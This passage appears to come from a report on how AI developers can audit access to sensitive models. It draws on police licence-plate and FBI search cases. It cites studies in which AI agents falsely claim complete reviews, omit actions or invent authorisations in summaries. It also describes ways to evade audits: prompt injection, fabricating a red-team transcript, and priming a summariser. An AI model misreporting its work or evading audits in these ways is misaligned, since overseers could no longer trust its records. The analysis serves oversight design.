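The number is different every time, so there is no use in copying an old signature. To lend an account like this, the detective would have had to hand over the device and the PIN, and he would have noticed that it was gone. A hardware credential therefore fixes the account firmly to a device, and makes it likely, though not certain, that the account holder is the person at the keyboard. (Some passkeys use the same method but copy the private key between a person's devices, or let people share it. A developer would have to disallow those.)

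Enrolment is the easiest step to abuse. An administrator can usually register a new device for any account, because employees lose their old ones. An executive with enough influence over an administrator could get a second device registered to the safety tester's account. The developer can make this harder by logging every enrolment and notifying the account holder through a channel the administrator does not control.

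A login at nine in the morning is also weak evidence of who is typing at four, because anyone can use an unlocked laptop under its owner's name, just as they could with a borrowed password. The remedy is to have users authenticate again for each session with a sensitive model. This works best if the device signs a value specific to the session. The login system can compute that value by hashing the random number, the session's identifier, the model version and the declared purpose, and send it to the device. The signature then goes into the log entry, where an auditor can check it.

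With this in place, the assistant could not log a session under the safety team's name without a team member's device. The tester could also check the signature to see whether her own device had approved a session she did not remember. Fresh authentication establishes who is at the keyboard only at the moment of the touch. Somebody else can sit down a minute later, so a long session needs further touches before the more sensitive steps, which users will find tedious.

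Horizon had a partial version of this from 2010. Each time a user logged on at a branch, the counter generated a new private key and signed the session's messages with it. The data centre signed the message that announced the matching public key. But the key belonged to the counter's software, so it linked a message to one log-on at one machine without showing who was using it. Jenkins explains that a privileged user could in theory read the data centre's private key from a database, create a false counter key, and re-sign a whole altered session before the nightly seal. He considered this very difficult and almost certain to be detected. Keeping the data centre's key inside a hardware module would have prevented the privileged user from copying it, though a user with enough access might still have got the module to sign.

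### Signed delegation to an AI agent

None of this deals with software that works on somebody's behalf. If an employee gives an agent her login, the log will show the same account whether she typed a prompt herself or the agent sent four thousand of them overnight. Signed delegation separates the two:

1. The agent gets a key of its own, and with it an identity separate from any employee's.
2. The employee uses her hardware credential to sign a short statement. It identifies the agent by its public key and sets out which model it may use, for what task and until when.
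3. The agent attaches this statement to each request and signs the request with its own key.
4. The server that runs the model checks both signatures and the limits, and the log records both identities.
5. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, it signs a further statement with the same limits or tighter ones. The log then has an unbroken chain from the last agent back to the employee.

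Parts of this are already in common use. OAuth, a standard for letting one application act on a user's account in another, has an extension with separate fields for the user and for the program acting on the user's behalf. But a central server usually confirms the delegation, and the user signs nothing. This is fine for most businesses, but less suitable when the people under suspicion may control the server, because they could use it to issue a delegation that the employee never made.

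Signed delegation identifies the program and whose credential authorised it. The agent's key does not show that its software is unaltered. That requires attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is running. The employee's signature also does not show that she wanted everything the agent did. An outsider can plant instructions in the web pages and emails an agent reads, and the agent may follow them. The log would correctly show that the employee had authorised the agent, even though the outsider was the requester for that part of the session.

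Shared agents cause a more ordinary version of the problem. Suppose an engineer sets up an agent that takes requests from anyone in a team's chat channel. If the engineer signs one delegation when the agent starts, every session will trace back to the engineer. The chain identifies the requester only if each person signs a delegation for their own request.

### The willing proxy

A requester can avoid all of these checks by asking somebody with legitimate access to run the session. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists a sheriff's deputy in Hall County, Georgia, who resigned after running ten unauthorised licence plate searches for a co-worker without access to the system. He appears from the entry to have used his own access. A security key would have confirmed his identity, as would a fresh authentication for every search. The log would have correctly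 identified the account and the person at the keyboard, but it would not have shown that the searches were for the co-worker.

Proxies agree for various reasons. The Institute for Justice also reports that San Jose fired an officer who allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, a police chief allegedly told other officers to track his ex-wife. This allegation is closest to the executive's situation, since the requester was the proxies' boss. Sometimes nobody involved seems to see the arrangement as evasion. 404 Media's *Emails Reveal the Casual Surveillance Alliance Between ICE and Local Police* describes a police analyst in Medford, Oregon, who ran plate searches for a federal immigration investigator and later asked for a search of a federal database in return.

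One response is to require officers to search through a proxy. Since an audit uncovered misuse in Gwinnett County, Georgia, officers have had to submit each search request with a justification to a supervisor, who runs the search if it is needed, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse*. An officer who wants to stalk somebody now has to deceive or recruit a supervisor. If the department keeps the requests alongside the search log, it has a record of both the requester and the person who ran the search. The search log alone would be less informative than before, because every search would be in a supervisor's name.

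An AI developer could do something similar by adding a requester field and having the requester sign it. Honest staff would fill it in, and auditors would learn a good deal about who was asking whom to do work. The executive could still make the request in person and sign nothing. The developer could also have the assistant at the keyboard sign a statement that nobody else had asked for the session. The assistant could still lie, but would have to sign a specific false statement instead of just leaving something out, and some assistants would refuse.

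## Does requiring a stated purpose produce true statements?

Requiring a stated purpose sometimes produces true statements. People who see nothing wrong with what they are doing often state their purpose frankly, even when the truth embarrasses their employer. Others write a word or two that would fit almost anything, and someone with a reason to lie can enter a false purpose as easily as a true one. Two large American systems, Flock's licence plate database and the FBI's store of intercepted messages, ask users why they are searching, and auditors, judges and reporters have examined many of the answers.

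Purpose is the hardest field in an access entry to get right because it describes an intention, which only the user knows and which can change. A tester may open a session for a real evaluation and truthfully log that purpose, but the entry becomes inaccurate if she uses the same unrestricted model for something private an hour later.

It also matters when users state their purpose. If they state it after the session, they can fit it to the result, which they wouldn't yet know if they stated it beforehand.

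### Flock's reason field

In The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance*, a Flock spokesperson said that officers cannot change the company's audit logs after the fact and that misuse is a small fraction of overall use. Preventing changes to the logs protects their integrity but doesn't ensure that the reasons officers enter are true.

Many stated reasons contain almost no information. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, a review of 11.4 million nationwide searches over six months found that in more than 14% of them, or about 1.6 million, the only reason entered was the word "investigation". Nearly every search by a police officer is an investigation of some kind, so these entries are hard to call false and of little use to an auditor.

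Other officers were candid. EFF, a digital rights group, found that school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district. The officers typed "residency verification" or just "RV" as the reason. Officers at 26 agencies gave noise complaints as theirs. The public learned from these entries about police uses of the cameras it had not known of, because the officers apparently saw no need to hide them.

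Stating a purpose candidly can expose officers to scrutiny. When EFF asked about a search that police in Davidson, North Carolina, had logged as "Employment Background", the chief called the entry a "poor choice of words". He said the search concerned a possible violation of a protective order, which had come up during a background check. In Delhi Township, Ohio, an inquiry about school residency searches led the police to change how they document such searches. The change may make entries more accurate, or it may only make officers more careful about how they word them.

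The ACLU expects officers to write less as they see what happens to colleagues who write more. Its main example is a search in Texas with the reason "had an abortion, search for female". It argues that nobody would have noticed the search without the word "abortion". The task-force group chats that Unraveled obtained provide some direct evidence that officers are learning this. One member complained of losing access to Flock after somebody had apparently typed "immigration" and drawn attention to the account.

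Software that reads the reason field has the same weakness. Flock built a filter that excludes searches of Illinois camera data when the stated reason contains a prohibited term, and agreed to similar filters for Oregon. An officer can avoid such a filter by wording the reason differently. Senator Ron Wyden, who had negotiated the Oregon agreement, later called it "meaningless" because officers could easily get around the filters. After the Texas search, Flock also reviewed all searches on its system and reported no credible case of police using it to find vulnerable women seeking healthcare. The ACLU replied that such a review could find only searches that officers had described that way.

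### What exposed the stalking cases

The Institute for Justice keeps a list, which it was still updating in autumn 2026, of police officers accused of using license plate readers to follow partners, former partners and people they were attracted to. It includes dozens of cases, most of them since 2024. Internal investigations first uncovered only a few of them. The institute notes that officers often give vague or inaccurate reasons for their searches, sometimes to avoid detection.

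The fullest example is from Milwaukee, where prosecutors charged an officer with misconduct for allegedly tracking his girlfriend and her former partner, according to Kilmer's *Milwaukee Cop Used Flock Cameras to Track Romantic Partner* (2026). One of the two had looked up their own plate on a website that published Flock audit logs. The log for two months in spring 2025 showed 55 searches for the former partner, and investigators then found 124 for the girlfriend. The officer, who has pleaded not guilty, gave "investigation" as the reason for every search.

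The discovery drew on the plate number and not on the reason field. The officer had no way to falsify the plate, because a search for a different one would have returned somebody else's movements. He also had no control over the recorded times or the search count. Other cases in the tally surfaced in similar ways. Reporters noticed unusual patterns in search data from Indian River County, Florida, and Georgetown, Indiana. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly searched for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times. Software that counted repeated searches for one plate could have flagged this without using the reason field, though it would miss someone who searched only once or twice.

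In January 2026, a Flock executive announced that the audit logs the company shares across its network would no longer show which officers were searching or what they were searching for. Kilmer points out that this would keep the Milwaukee searches hidden if they happened today. The former partner could not have found the entries without the plate, and nobody outside the department could have seen that they belonged together without the officer's identity. The change has a reasonable privacy argument behind it, since a public list of searched plates shows whom the police are interested in. But it removed fields that the officer could not fake and left readers more dependent on the stated purpose, which he could fake. Some outside detection continued. The institute dates the Georgetown and Indian River cases to July and September 2026, and both involved public search data.

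The prompt is the closest equivalent of the plate in an AI access log, because the executive has to type real questions about real election officials to get useful answers. But the log entry holds only a hash, so an official has nothing to look up, and an auditor needs the transcript to read the questions.

### The FBI's written justifications

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the collection also contains Americans' messages. FBI staff can search their share of it using an American's name, phone number or email address. Each search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts that make finding it likely, and avoid retrieving more than necessary.

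In 2018, the court that supervises the programme found that the FBI had run large numbers of unjustified searches on Americans and did not require staff to document their reasons adequately. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) already required this. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes how the FBI then tightened the requirement in stages.

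| From | What a user had to do to search for an American |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Pick a reason from a menu, or type one, before reading the messages found |
| Autumn 2021 | Type the specific facts behind the search before reading the messages |
| September 2023 | Type those facts before running the search at all |
| April 2024 | Also get approval beforehand, in practice from an FBI attorney |

The menu did not solve the problem. In November 2020, the court wrote that the FBI's failure to apply the search standard was more widespread than previously believed. In 2020 and 2021, the Justice Department reported violations that included searches on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court also doubted that choosing from a list counted as a written statement of facts. The FBI changed when staff had to enter a justification in 2023, because some had found ways to read the results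 without entering one.

Compliance improved after FBI users had to type their own reasons for searches. Of the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, about 9.4% failed the standard in 2021, 3.1% in 2022, and less than 1% in the year from April 2024. The inspector general thinks the written justification contributed, by making people consider the standard before they searched and by giving auditors something to assess. But the FBI also changed its systems in 2021 to leave Section 702 data out of searches unless the user asked for it, began requiring approval for large batches, and expanded its training. The inspector general did not try to separate the effects of these changes.

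The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (March 2025) reports less steady failure rates. The rate was 1.8% in the reviews that the court summarised in April 2023, 4.2% a year later, 1.1% in September 2024 and 0.9% in the latest set. These reviews covered different offices, and one of the latest found that 46 of 396 searches failed. The improvement since 2021 looks real, but the exact rate depends a good deal on which offices the auditors review.

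It also matters what the auditors were testing. After April 2024, they reviewed every search that FBI staff had labelled as concerning an American. In the first year there were about 9,089, and 127 broke some rule. Of these, 68 failed the search standard itself:

- 37 because of typing errors in the search term
- 13 because the user searched more broadly than the approval allowed
- 18 because the user lacked sufficient facts

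None of these categories is a lie about purpose. An auditor can judge whether the facts in a justification would support the search, and can ask the user about it. If an agent had both a good official reason and a private reason to search for someone, the written justification would probably pass. The low failure rate is therefore good evidence that staff now understand the rules, but much weaker evidence that they state their motives truthfully.

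An episode at the FBI bears on whether stated purposes are true. The law once required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The FBI never applied for one, and the department reported that over one three-month period staff had run no such searches on Americans. The court said this "strains credulity". Users could choose among several purposes, and almost nobody declared the one that brought extra work. Congress has since banned most searches of this kind. The FBI's system now blocks a user who selects "evidence of a crime" as the purpose, but it has to rely on the user to select it.

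The system asks for a justification only if the user first declares that the search term relates to an American. In 2021, department lawyers found more than 60,000 searches with the wrong label, and over 90% of those errors were Americans labelled as foreigners. The problem is now much smaller. Of the searches labelled as foreign that the lawyers sampled after April 2024, 0.6% concerned Americans, and more than half of those came from one user working from outdated guidance.

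### The filter tool

In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system. A user who had opened the messages of a foreign target could see a list of the people in contact with that target, pick one, and read that person's messages. The lawyers concluded that each pick was a new search. If the person was American, the user should have obtained approval and written a justification. The system had required neither and had not recorded the searches.

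According to the inspector general, this happened because use of the filter "had not previously been considered a query action". The court noted in March 2025 that the lawyers had no historical data with which to check the searches. The lawyers judged that "most, but not necessarily all" of them would have met the standard if the original search did, since the filter only narrowed its results. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, rebuilt it to record each use and show the usual prompts, and later switched it back on. The FBI's formal reply to the inspector general does not mention the filter. In the reply, the FBI welcomes the finding that the reforms had sharply reduced violations and promises to keep working with the department to review every search on an American.

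The FBI's count of searches on Americans fell from 57,094 in the year to November 2023 to 5,518 in the following year. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a policy institute that wants a warrant requirement, argues that the second figure is incomplete because it leaves out searches made with the filter, and that the true number is probably unknowable. It makes the same point about the compliance rate, which covers only recorded searches. Both points seem right, although the department's view that most of the missing searches were proper is also plausible. The problem is that the record is incomplete, so better justifications on the official form would not have helped. An AI developer would have the same gap if staff had to state a purpose on the login page but could also reach the model through a testing script that did not require one.

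The problem may not be over. In a ruling of 17 March 2026, a judge of the same court raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to an anonymous source in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The ruling was still secret in late November, when the privacy group EPIC sued for its release. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that the court approved in March, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains.

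### The case for asking anyway

Even the ACLU thinks police should keep the purpose field, although the evidence so far might suggest dropping it. The group thinks logging should be standard practice but is not a sufficient check.

One argument for requiring a stated purpose is that some people who would misuse a system if nobody asked will hesitate to type a lie under their own name. The size of this effect is hard to measure because searches that never happen leave no record. The requirement can also deter legitimate searches. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that staff had stopped running searches they ought to run, and blamed the paperwork, fatigue with audits and fear of discipline, which some employees called "FISA jail". None of the users the inspector general interviewed admitted to being reluctant. A developer that made its safety testers justify every prompt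 could get less safety testing.

A stated purpose also commits the user to an explanation, which an investigator can check if it is specific enough. An officer's entry of "investigation" is too vague to check. "Robustness evaluation" is a little better, because an evaluation normally has a plan, results and colleagues who know about it. If an investigator asked the safety team for the results of the executive's evaluation, there would be none. Without the entry, the executive could wait to see what the investigator knew and then choose an explanation. Stated purposes also help honest users. One FBI office requires written justifications even for searches on foreigners, and its staff told the inspector general that they valued having a record from the time because auditors may ask about a search months later.

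The third argument is that an employer can punish a false statement even when it can't prove what lay behind it. This is especially useful where the underlying conduct might be legal, as some forms of political pressure are. A board that wanted to dismiss the executive could show that there was no evaluation and that the executive had arranged for a log entry recording one. It would not have to show that the plan to pressure election officials broke the law. For this to work, the developer needs a rule that makes false entries a serious offence in themselves, and somebody with the power to apply it to an executive. The FBI's disciplinary rules sensibly separate carelessness from deceit. A first negligent search leads to retraining and a third to a review of whether the employee should keep access, while suspected intentional misconduct goes straight to the division that investigates employees.

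### Menus, case numbers and prior approval

Developers could strengthen the purpose field in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they leave to the user's word.

A fixed menu of purposes takes the least effort to administer. Software can verify that the user chose a permitted option, and auditors can count how often each user chooses each one. If one person accounts for most of a company's "robustness evaluations" and doesn't work in safety, that is worth asking about. But a menu doesn't establish that the choice was true, and it removes the revealing details people volunteer in their own words. A Flock menu with "missing person" as an option would have hidden the details of the Texas search. The FBI's experience suggests using a menu to sort entries and a text box to record the facts.

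Case numbers do better if something checks them. Flock lets police departments require one for each search, but the ACLU warns that officers can invent a number or enter the wrong one. Civil rights lawyers told it that police sometimes file body camera footage under an incorrect number so that nobody can find it. A number that an officer merely types is another unsupported claim. If the search system were connected to the department's case system, it could check that:

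1. the case exists and was open at the time of the search;
2. the officer was assigned to it;
3. the plate appears somewhere in the case file.

The first two checks would stop invented case numbers, but an officer looking up his ex-girlfriend's plate could still cite one of his real cases. The third would stop most of this misuse, because he would also have to put her plate into a file that prosecutors and colleagues might read. The checks would help the public less. As the ACLU notes, a case number means nothing to someone who can't see the file, so it should accompany the written reason rather than replace it.

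An AI developer could match sessions to numbered evaluation requests in the same way. The request would need to come from someone other than the user and specify the model, the dates and roughly how many sessions the work should take. If executives could open requests themselves, a match would prove very little.

Prior approval by a second person does the most to make stated purposes true, provided the approval names the exact task. FBI attorneys approve particular search terms, with any limits on dates or case files, and an approval lasts at most 180 days. The search system only asks the user to type the approver's name and the date, which the user could make up. But FBI policy also requires staff to file the approval for a sensitive search in the bureau's case management system, where an auditor can look for it. Because the approvals are specific, auditors could catch users who misspelled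 a term or left off an agreed limit. They also found 49 searches that met the standard but had no approval, nearly half of them in the first two months of the new rule.

So this method can verify that a second person approved a task and that the user then carried it out. It can't verify the user's stated reason, since the approver usually knows only what the user has told them. Approvers can still question a request. Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, personally reviewed searches on politicians and journalists, sent some requests back to be narrowed, and refused several.

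The FBI keeps no record of the refused requests. The inspector general recommended that it do so, but the FBI replied that only approved requests lead to searches, so tracking the others would cost money without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general disagreed and suggested tracking them in a spreadsheet. For an access log, the inspector general has the better argument. A refused request shows what someone wanted before they learned which reasons were acceptable, and an auditor could compare it with the reason given in that person's next request.

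The approver also has to be free to refuse. Congress barred political appointees from approving the FBI's most sensitive searches, and an AI developer would need a similar rule to stop an executive's staff from approving that executive's requests. Delay is another drawback, since some of the FBI's sensitive requests waited weeks or months for an answer.

The exact task is also harder to specify for a conversation with a model than for a database search. An approval for "two hours of adversarial testing on the unrestricted model" would cover the executive's session. A stricter approval could list the permitted prompts, and the software could reject any others. That would suit a standard test, which runs the same questions every time, but red-team testers often learn most by following up on unexpected answers.

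## Can a summary stand in for the full record of a session?

A summary can stand in for a transcript only while the transcript still exists and someone independent can read it. Otherwise readers have to trust whoever wrote the summary, and there is now considerable evidence that AI models, like people, often describe their own work wrongly.

### Why logs hold summaries

Board members need summaries mainly because the full records are too long for them to read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 coding sessions that developers recorded while working with AI agents. The transcripts ran to almost 2.7 million turns, or about 460 per session.

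Transcripts are also risky to share. An engineer's session may contain passwords or unreleased code, another employee's may contain personal details, and a tester's session with an unrestricted model may contain a usable answer to a question about weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything behind the company's safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. So the log contains a line or two describing the session, and the transcript stays in a more restricted store.

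### False, selective and split

The summary in the executive's entry is false because the session contained no red-team prompts. Suppose instead the assistant had run twenty minutes of real red-team prompts before spending two hours on the election officials. "Red-team prompts" would then be true of part of the session. An auditor who read only the first few pages of the transcript would accept the summary, and the assistant could later say it was merely short. Every summary leaves things out, so the test should be whether it omits something that would have changed the reader's decision.

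The executive could also get the plan even if every summary were accurate. On Monday, a session compiles public biographies of election officials. On Wednesday, another reviews research on how people respond to pressure. On Friday, a third lists the dates by which officials must certify results. Each summary describes its session fully and correctly and lists the declared purpose as "background research". An auditor who compared any of the three with its transcript would find nothing wrong, because the executive assembles the plan only in their own notes.

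A reviewer can catch a project split across sessions only by reading one person's sessions side by side, so Forethought wants developers to look for patterns across many sessions. That would not work if three assistants each ran one session under their own names.

### Who writes the summary

The user knows the session best but may also have the most to hide. Summaries written by users would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses as the reasons police officers type into Flock's database.

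The developer could instead have the model that did the work write the summary. This takes little extra work, and the user doesn't control the wording unless they tell the model what to write, but it is not very reliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were small enough for each model to take in at once. The researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to mislead. Software then checked the transcript and counted a file as opened if even one line unique to that file had reached the model.

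In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The final reports of those 774 runs divided as follows:

| What the report contained | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim to have reviewed everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| No mention of the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| An admission that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

The first two rows are close to the false summary and the selective one. Models differed in which kind they produced. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the other 25. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but failed to mention the gap in 54. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The experiment tested one kind of claim on one kind of task, so 80% is not a general rate for misleading summaries,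 but it shows that models can get a simple fact about their own session wrong even when the correct answer is available to them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured what agents leave out in ordinary use by comparing their final messages with logs of 355,942 tool calls, which the surrounding software had recorded. The messages referred to about one action in eleven, and a second model given only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Many of these omissions are harmless, since nobody wants a summary that lists every file an agent looked at. But the messages covered about the same share of the work whether or not a developer later had to correct the session, so the amount left out did not indicate which sessions had problems.

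They also found that the further an agent's work departed from its stated plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan. This is a problem for an access log because if a session started as a robustness evaluation and became something else, the model might well still summarise it as one.

The overall rate of false summaries is harder to estimate. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported, and in 679 of them (10.3%) an agent misdescribed its own actions. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. Both figures are shares of failures, not of all summaries, so neither gives the chance that a given summary is false.

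Long sessions add another source of error. An agent that runs out of room for text writes itself a summary and continues from that, so its final account may be a summary of a summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined these handoff notes in small open-weight models for statements about permissions that contradicted the record. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of the readable notes contained an invented restriction, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained an invented authorisation. The real rates may be higher, because the researchers checked only notes that an automatic rule had flagged. If an invented authorisation reached an access log, the log would record an approval that nobody gave.

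The remaining option is a separate model that reads the transcript afterwards. It had no part in the work, and the user doesn't control its instructions. Such models do fairly well on ordinary material. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) tested 28 models on conversations that included meetings, screenplays and customer service. Several of the stronger ones scored between about 94% and 96% for faithfulness, or how well a summary agrees with its source. Letting a model reason at length before answering made summaries more complete and concise but no more faithful. The faithfulness score of one version of Qwen3 fell from 95.3% to 93.9%.

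Checking somebody else's account against a log seems to be harder. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand, and the model agreed with them on only 55. Most of the errors favoured the agent, as the model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the log did not support. The researchers drew no conclusions from that measure. A stronger model would probably do better, but a model that tends to accept unsupported claims is unsuitable for this job.

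A dishonest user can also write prompts to mislead the summariser. The executive could open the session by typing that everything that follows is a test with fictional officials. Real red-team prompts often begin like that, and a model given only the transcript might repeat the claim in its summary. Having ordinary software extract the facts it can, as Smyth and colleagues did with the files, would partly address this. If the summary came with the session's length, the number of prompts and a list of the people named in them, the session would be harder to pass off as routine testing.

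### Committing to the transcript

Whoever writes the summary, an auditor can check it later against the transcript, using the hash in the entry as a commitment. It is safer to hash the transcript together with a salt:

```
commitment = HASH(salt || transcript)
```

The salt is a long random string, different for every session. Without it, a reader who suspected that a short session consisted of some particular prompt and reply could hash that text and see whether the result matched. The full procedure is:

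1. When the session ends, the software that stores transcripts picks a salt, computes the commitment and puts it in the entry.
2. The salt and the transcript go into a restricted store, and the log receives neither.
3. Later, the auditor chooses an entry, and the store hands over its salt and transcript.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation. If the result matches the entry, the auditor reads the transcript and compares it with the summary.

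Birkholz and colleagues anticipate a similar arrangement in their standard for logs of signed statements. Under that standard, an auditor may need access to both the log and the storage systems beside it.

In the running example, the storage software hashed the real session, so the executive could not replace it with a harmless one when an auditor asked for E6. The executive could still have the transcript or the salt deleted, which would make the commitment impossible to check. The audit rules should treat a missing transcript as a failed check, because otherwise losing transcripts would be the easiest way to pass.

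None of this helps if the submitter computes the hash. The assistant could ask a model to write two hours of convincing red-team dialogue, hash it, and store it in place of the real session. The hash would match the transcript and the summary would describe it accurately, even though the session never took place. To expose this, an auditor would need evidence from outside the transcript, such as another party's record of the session or a re-run of the model.

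### How many transcripts an auditor has to open

An auditor can't read every entry, but can choose a random sample after the entries can no longer be changed, so a submitter doesn't know in advance which ones need to be true. Suppose a log has 10,000 entries, 10 of them false, and the auditor opens 300. The sample has a 97% chance of missing any given false entry, and a chance of about 0.97^10, or 74%, of missing all ten. The auditor therefore opens at least one false entry about 26% of the time.

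In general, for *N* entries of which *k* are false, opening *n* of them gives:

```
chance of opening at least one false entry ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k
```

| False entries in 10,000 | Transcripts opened | Chance of opening at least one false entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3% |
| 10 | 300 | 26% |
| 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 65% |
| 10 | 2,600 | 95% |

Random audits are therefore good at finding widespread carelessness but would probably miss an executive who falsified one entry. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false entry among 10,000, the auditor would need to open 9,500 of them. Someone who keeps lying is more likely to be caught. If each month brought 10,000 new entries, ten of them false, and the auditor opened 300 every month, the auditor would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one false entry within a year.

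The auditor can also narrow the search. If all ten false entries concerned an unrestricted model that accounted for 1,000 of the sessions, an auditor who opened 300 of those sessions would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one false entry. The narrowing should rely on fields that software fills in, such as the model version and the time, because an auditor who skipped the safety team's entries as low risk would miss E6.

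These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false entry they open. If they recognised only half, the 26% would fall to about 14%. The executive's session would be easy to recognise because it names real officials, but ten minutes of planning in the middle of a long, genuine evaluation would be much easier to miss. Sampling cannot expose the split project at any sample size, because none of its entries is false.

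Full transcripts would also take a long time to read. At 460 turns per session, 2,600 transcripts would come to about 1.2 million turns. In practice a model would have to read them first, and it might accept claims that the transcripts don't support, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

### Who could open the samples

Letting outsiders read transcripts creates a security risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists accidental exposure and stolen credentials among the dangers of giving evaluators access. It also describes a standoff in which developers restrict access for security reasons while evaluators lack the information they need. In autumn 2026, two developers began to let evaluators work inside the company instead.

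In October, Anthropic gave what it calls employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. If those teams can open staff transcripts, the six could too. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

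Redactions can still remove a lot of evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose this and publish its main conclusions about risk. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies. Except where the report noted otherwise, they removed nothing important to its conclusions.

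OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, including when staff use them internally. An auditor of the access log would instead examine the staff's conduct.

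Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest to describing an auditor who opens samples. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may review "a large number of transcripts" from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. This falls short of a random audit, in which the auditor chooses and a refusal counts against the developer. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which partly achieves the same effect.

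An auditor who found a suspicious transcript would also want to ask people about it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. An auditor looking into E6 would want to ask the safety team about it without the executive hearing about the inquiry first.

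Short pilots also let a careful person wait until the evaluators leave. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Commitments help too, because an evaluator who arrives in December can open a session from March if the developer has kept the transcript.

The result of a log audit should be easier to publish than most evaluation findings. "We opened 300 transcripts and two did not match their summaries" reveals no trade secrets or dangerous material. But Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results related to models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the executive used such a model. If Transluce found a session like that, the finding would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report, and the public might never hear of it.

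## Can a second record, kept by someone else, expose a false entry?

A second record can expose a false entry if the submitter cannot change that record and it covers the misstated fact. Few records meet both conditions. For example, a meter on the model's servers can show that somebody used the model on an evening with no entries, but it cannot show that an entry describing the use as a "robustness evaluation" is false.

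### When records can settle a claim

Zhao works out what an auditor can conclude when the party under audit wrote some of the records. In the example of the email agent, whose log lists three emails while the mail gateway lists four, the firm claims that every external email with an attachment met its policy. Under the policy, a person has to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends anything, and a separate authorization server records the approval. The auditor can reach one of three verdicts on the claim:

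- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records cover every email the agent sent, and each email met the policy.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish at least one email that broke the policy. If the breach is a missing approval, the record of approvals has to be complete for that period.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the question.

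A rule for choosing between these verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Zhao assumes, as before, that the firm may leave actions out of its own log but never invents them, and that independent writers such as the gateway accurately record whatever passes through them.

The argument from two possible histories, which showed that the firm's log alone could not settle the claim, also applies when the auditor has independent records. Suppose every email in the records had approval, but the agent can also send email by a route that avoids the gateway. If it sends an unapproved email that way and the firm leaves it out of its own log, the auditor receives the same records as if the email had never been sent. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

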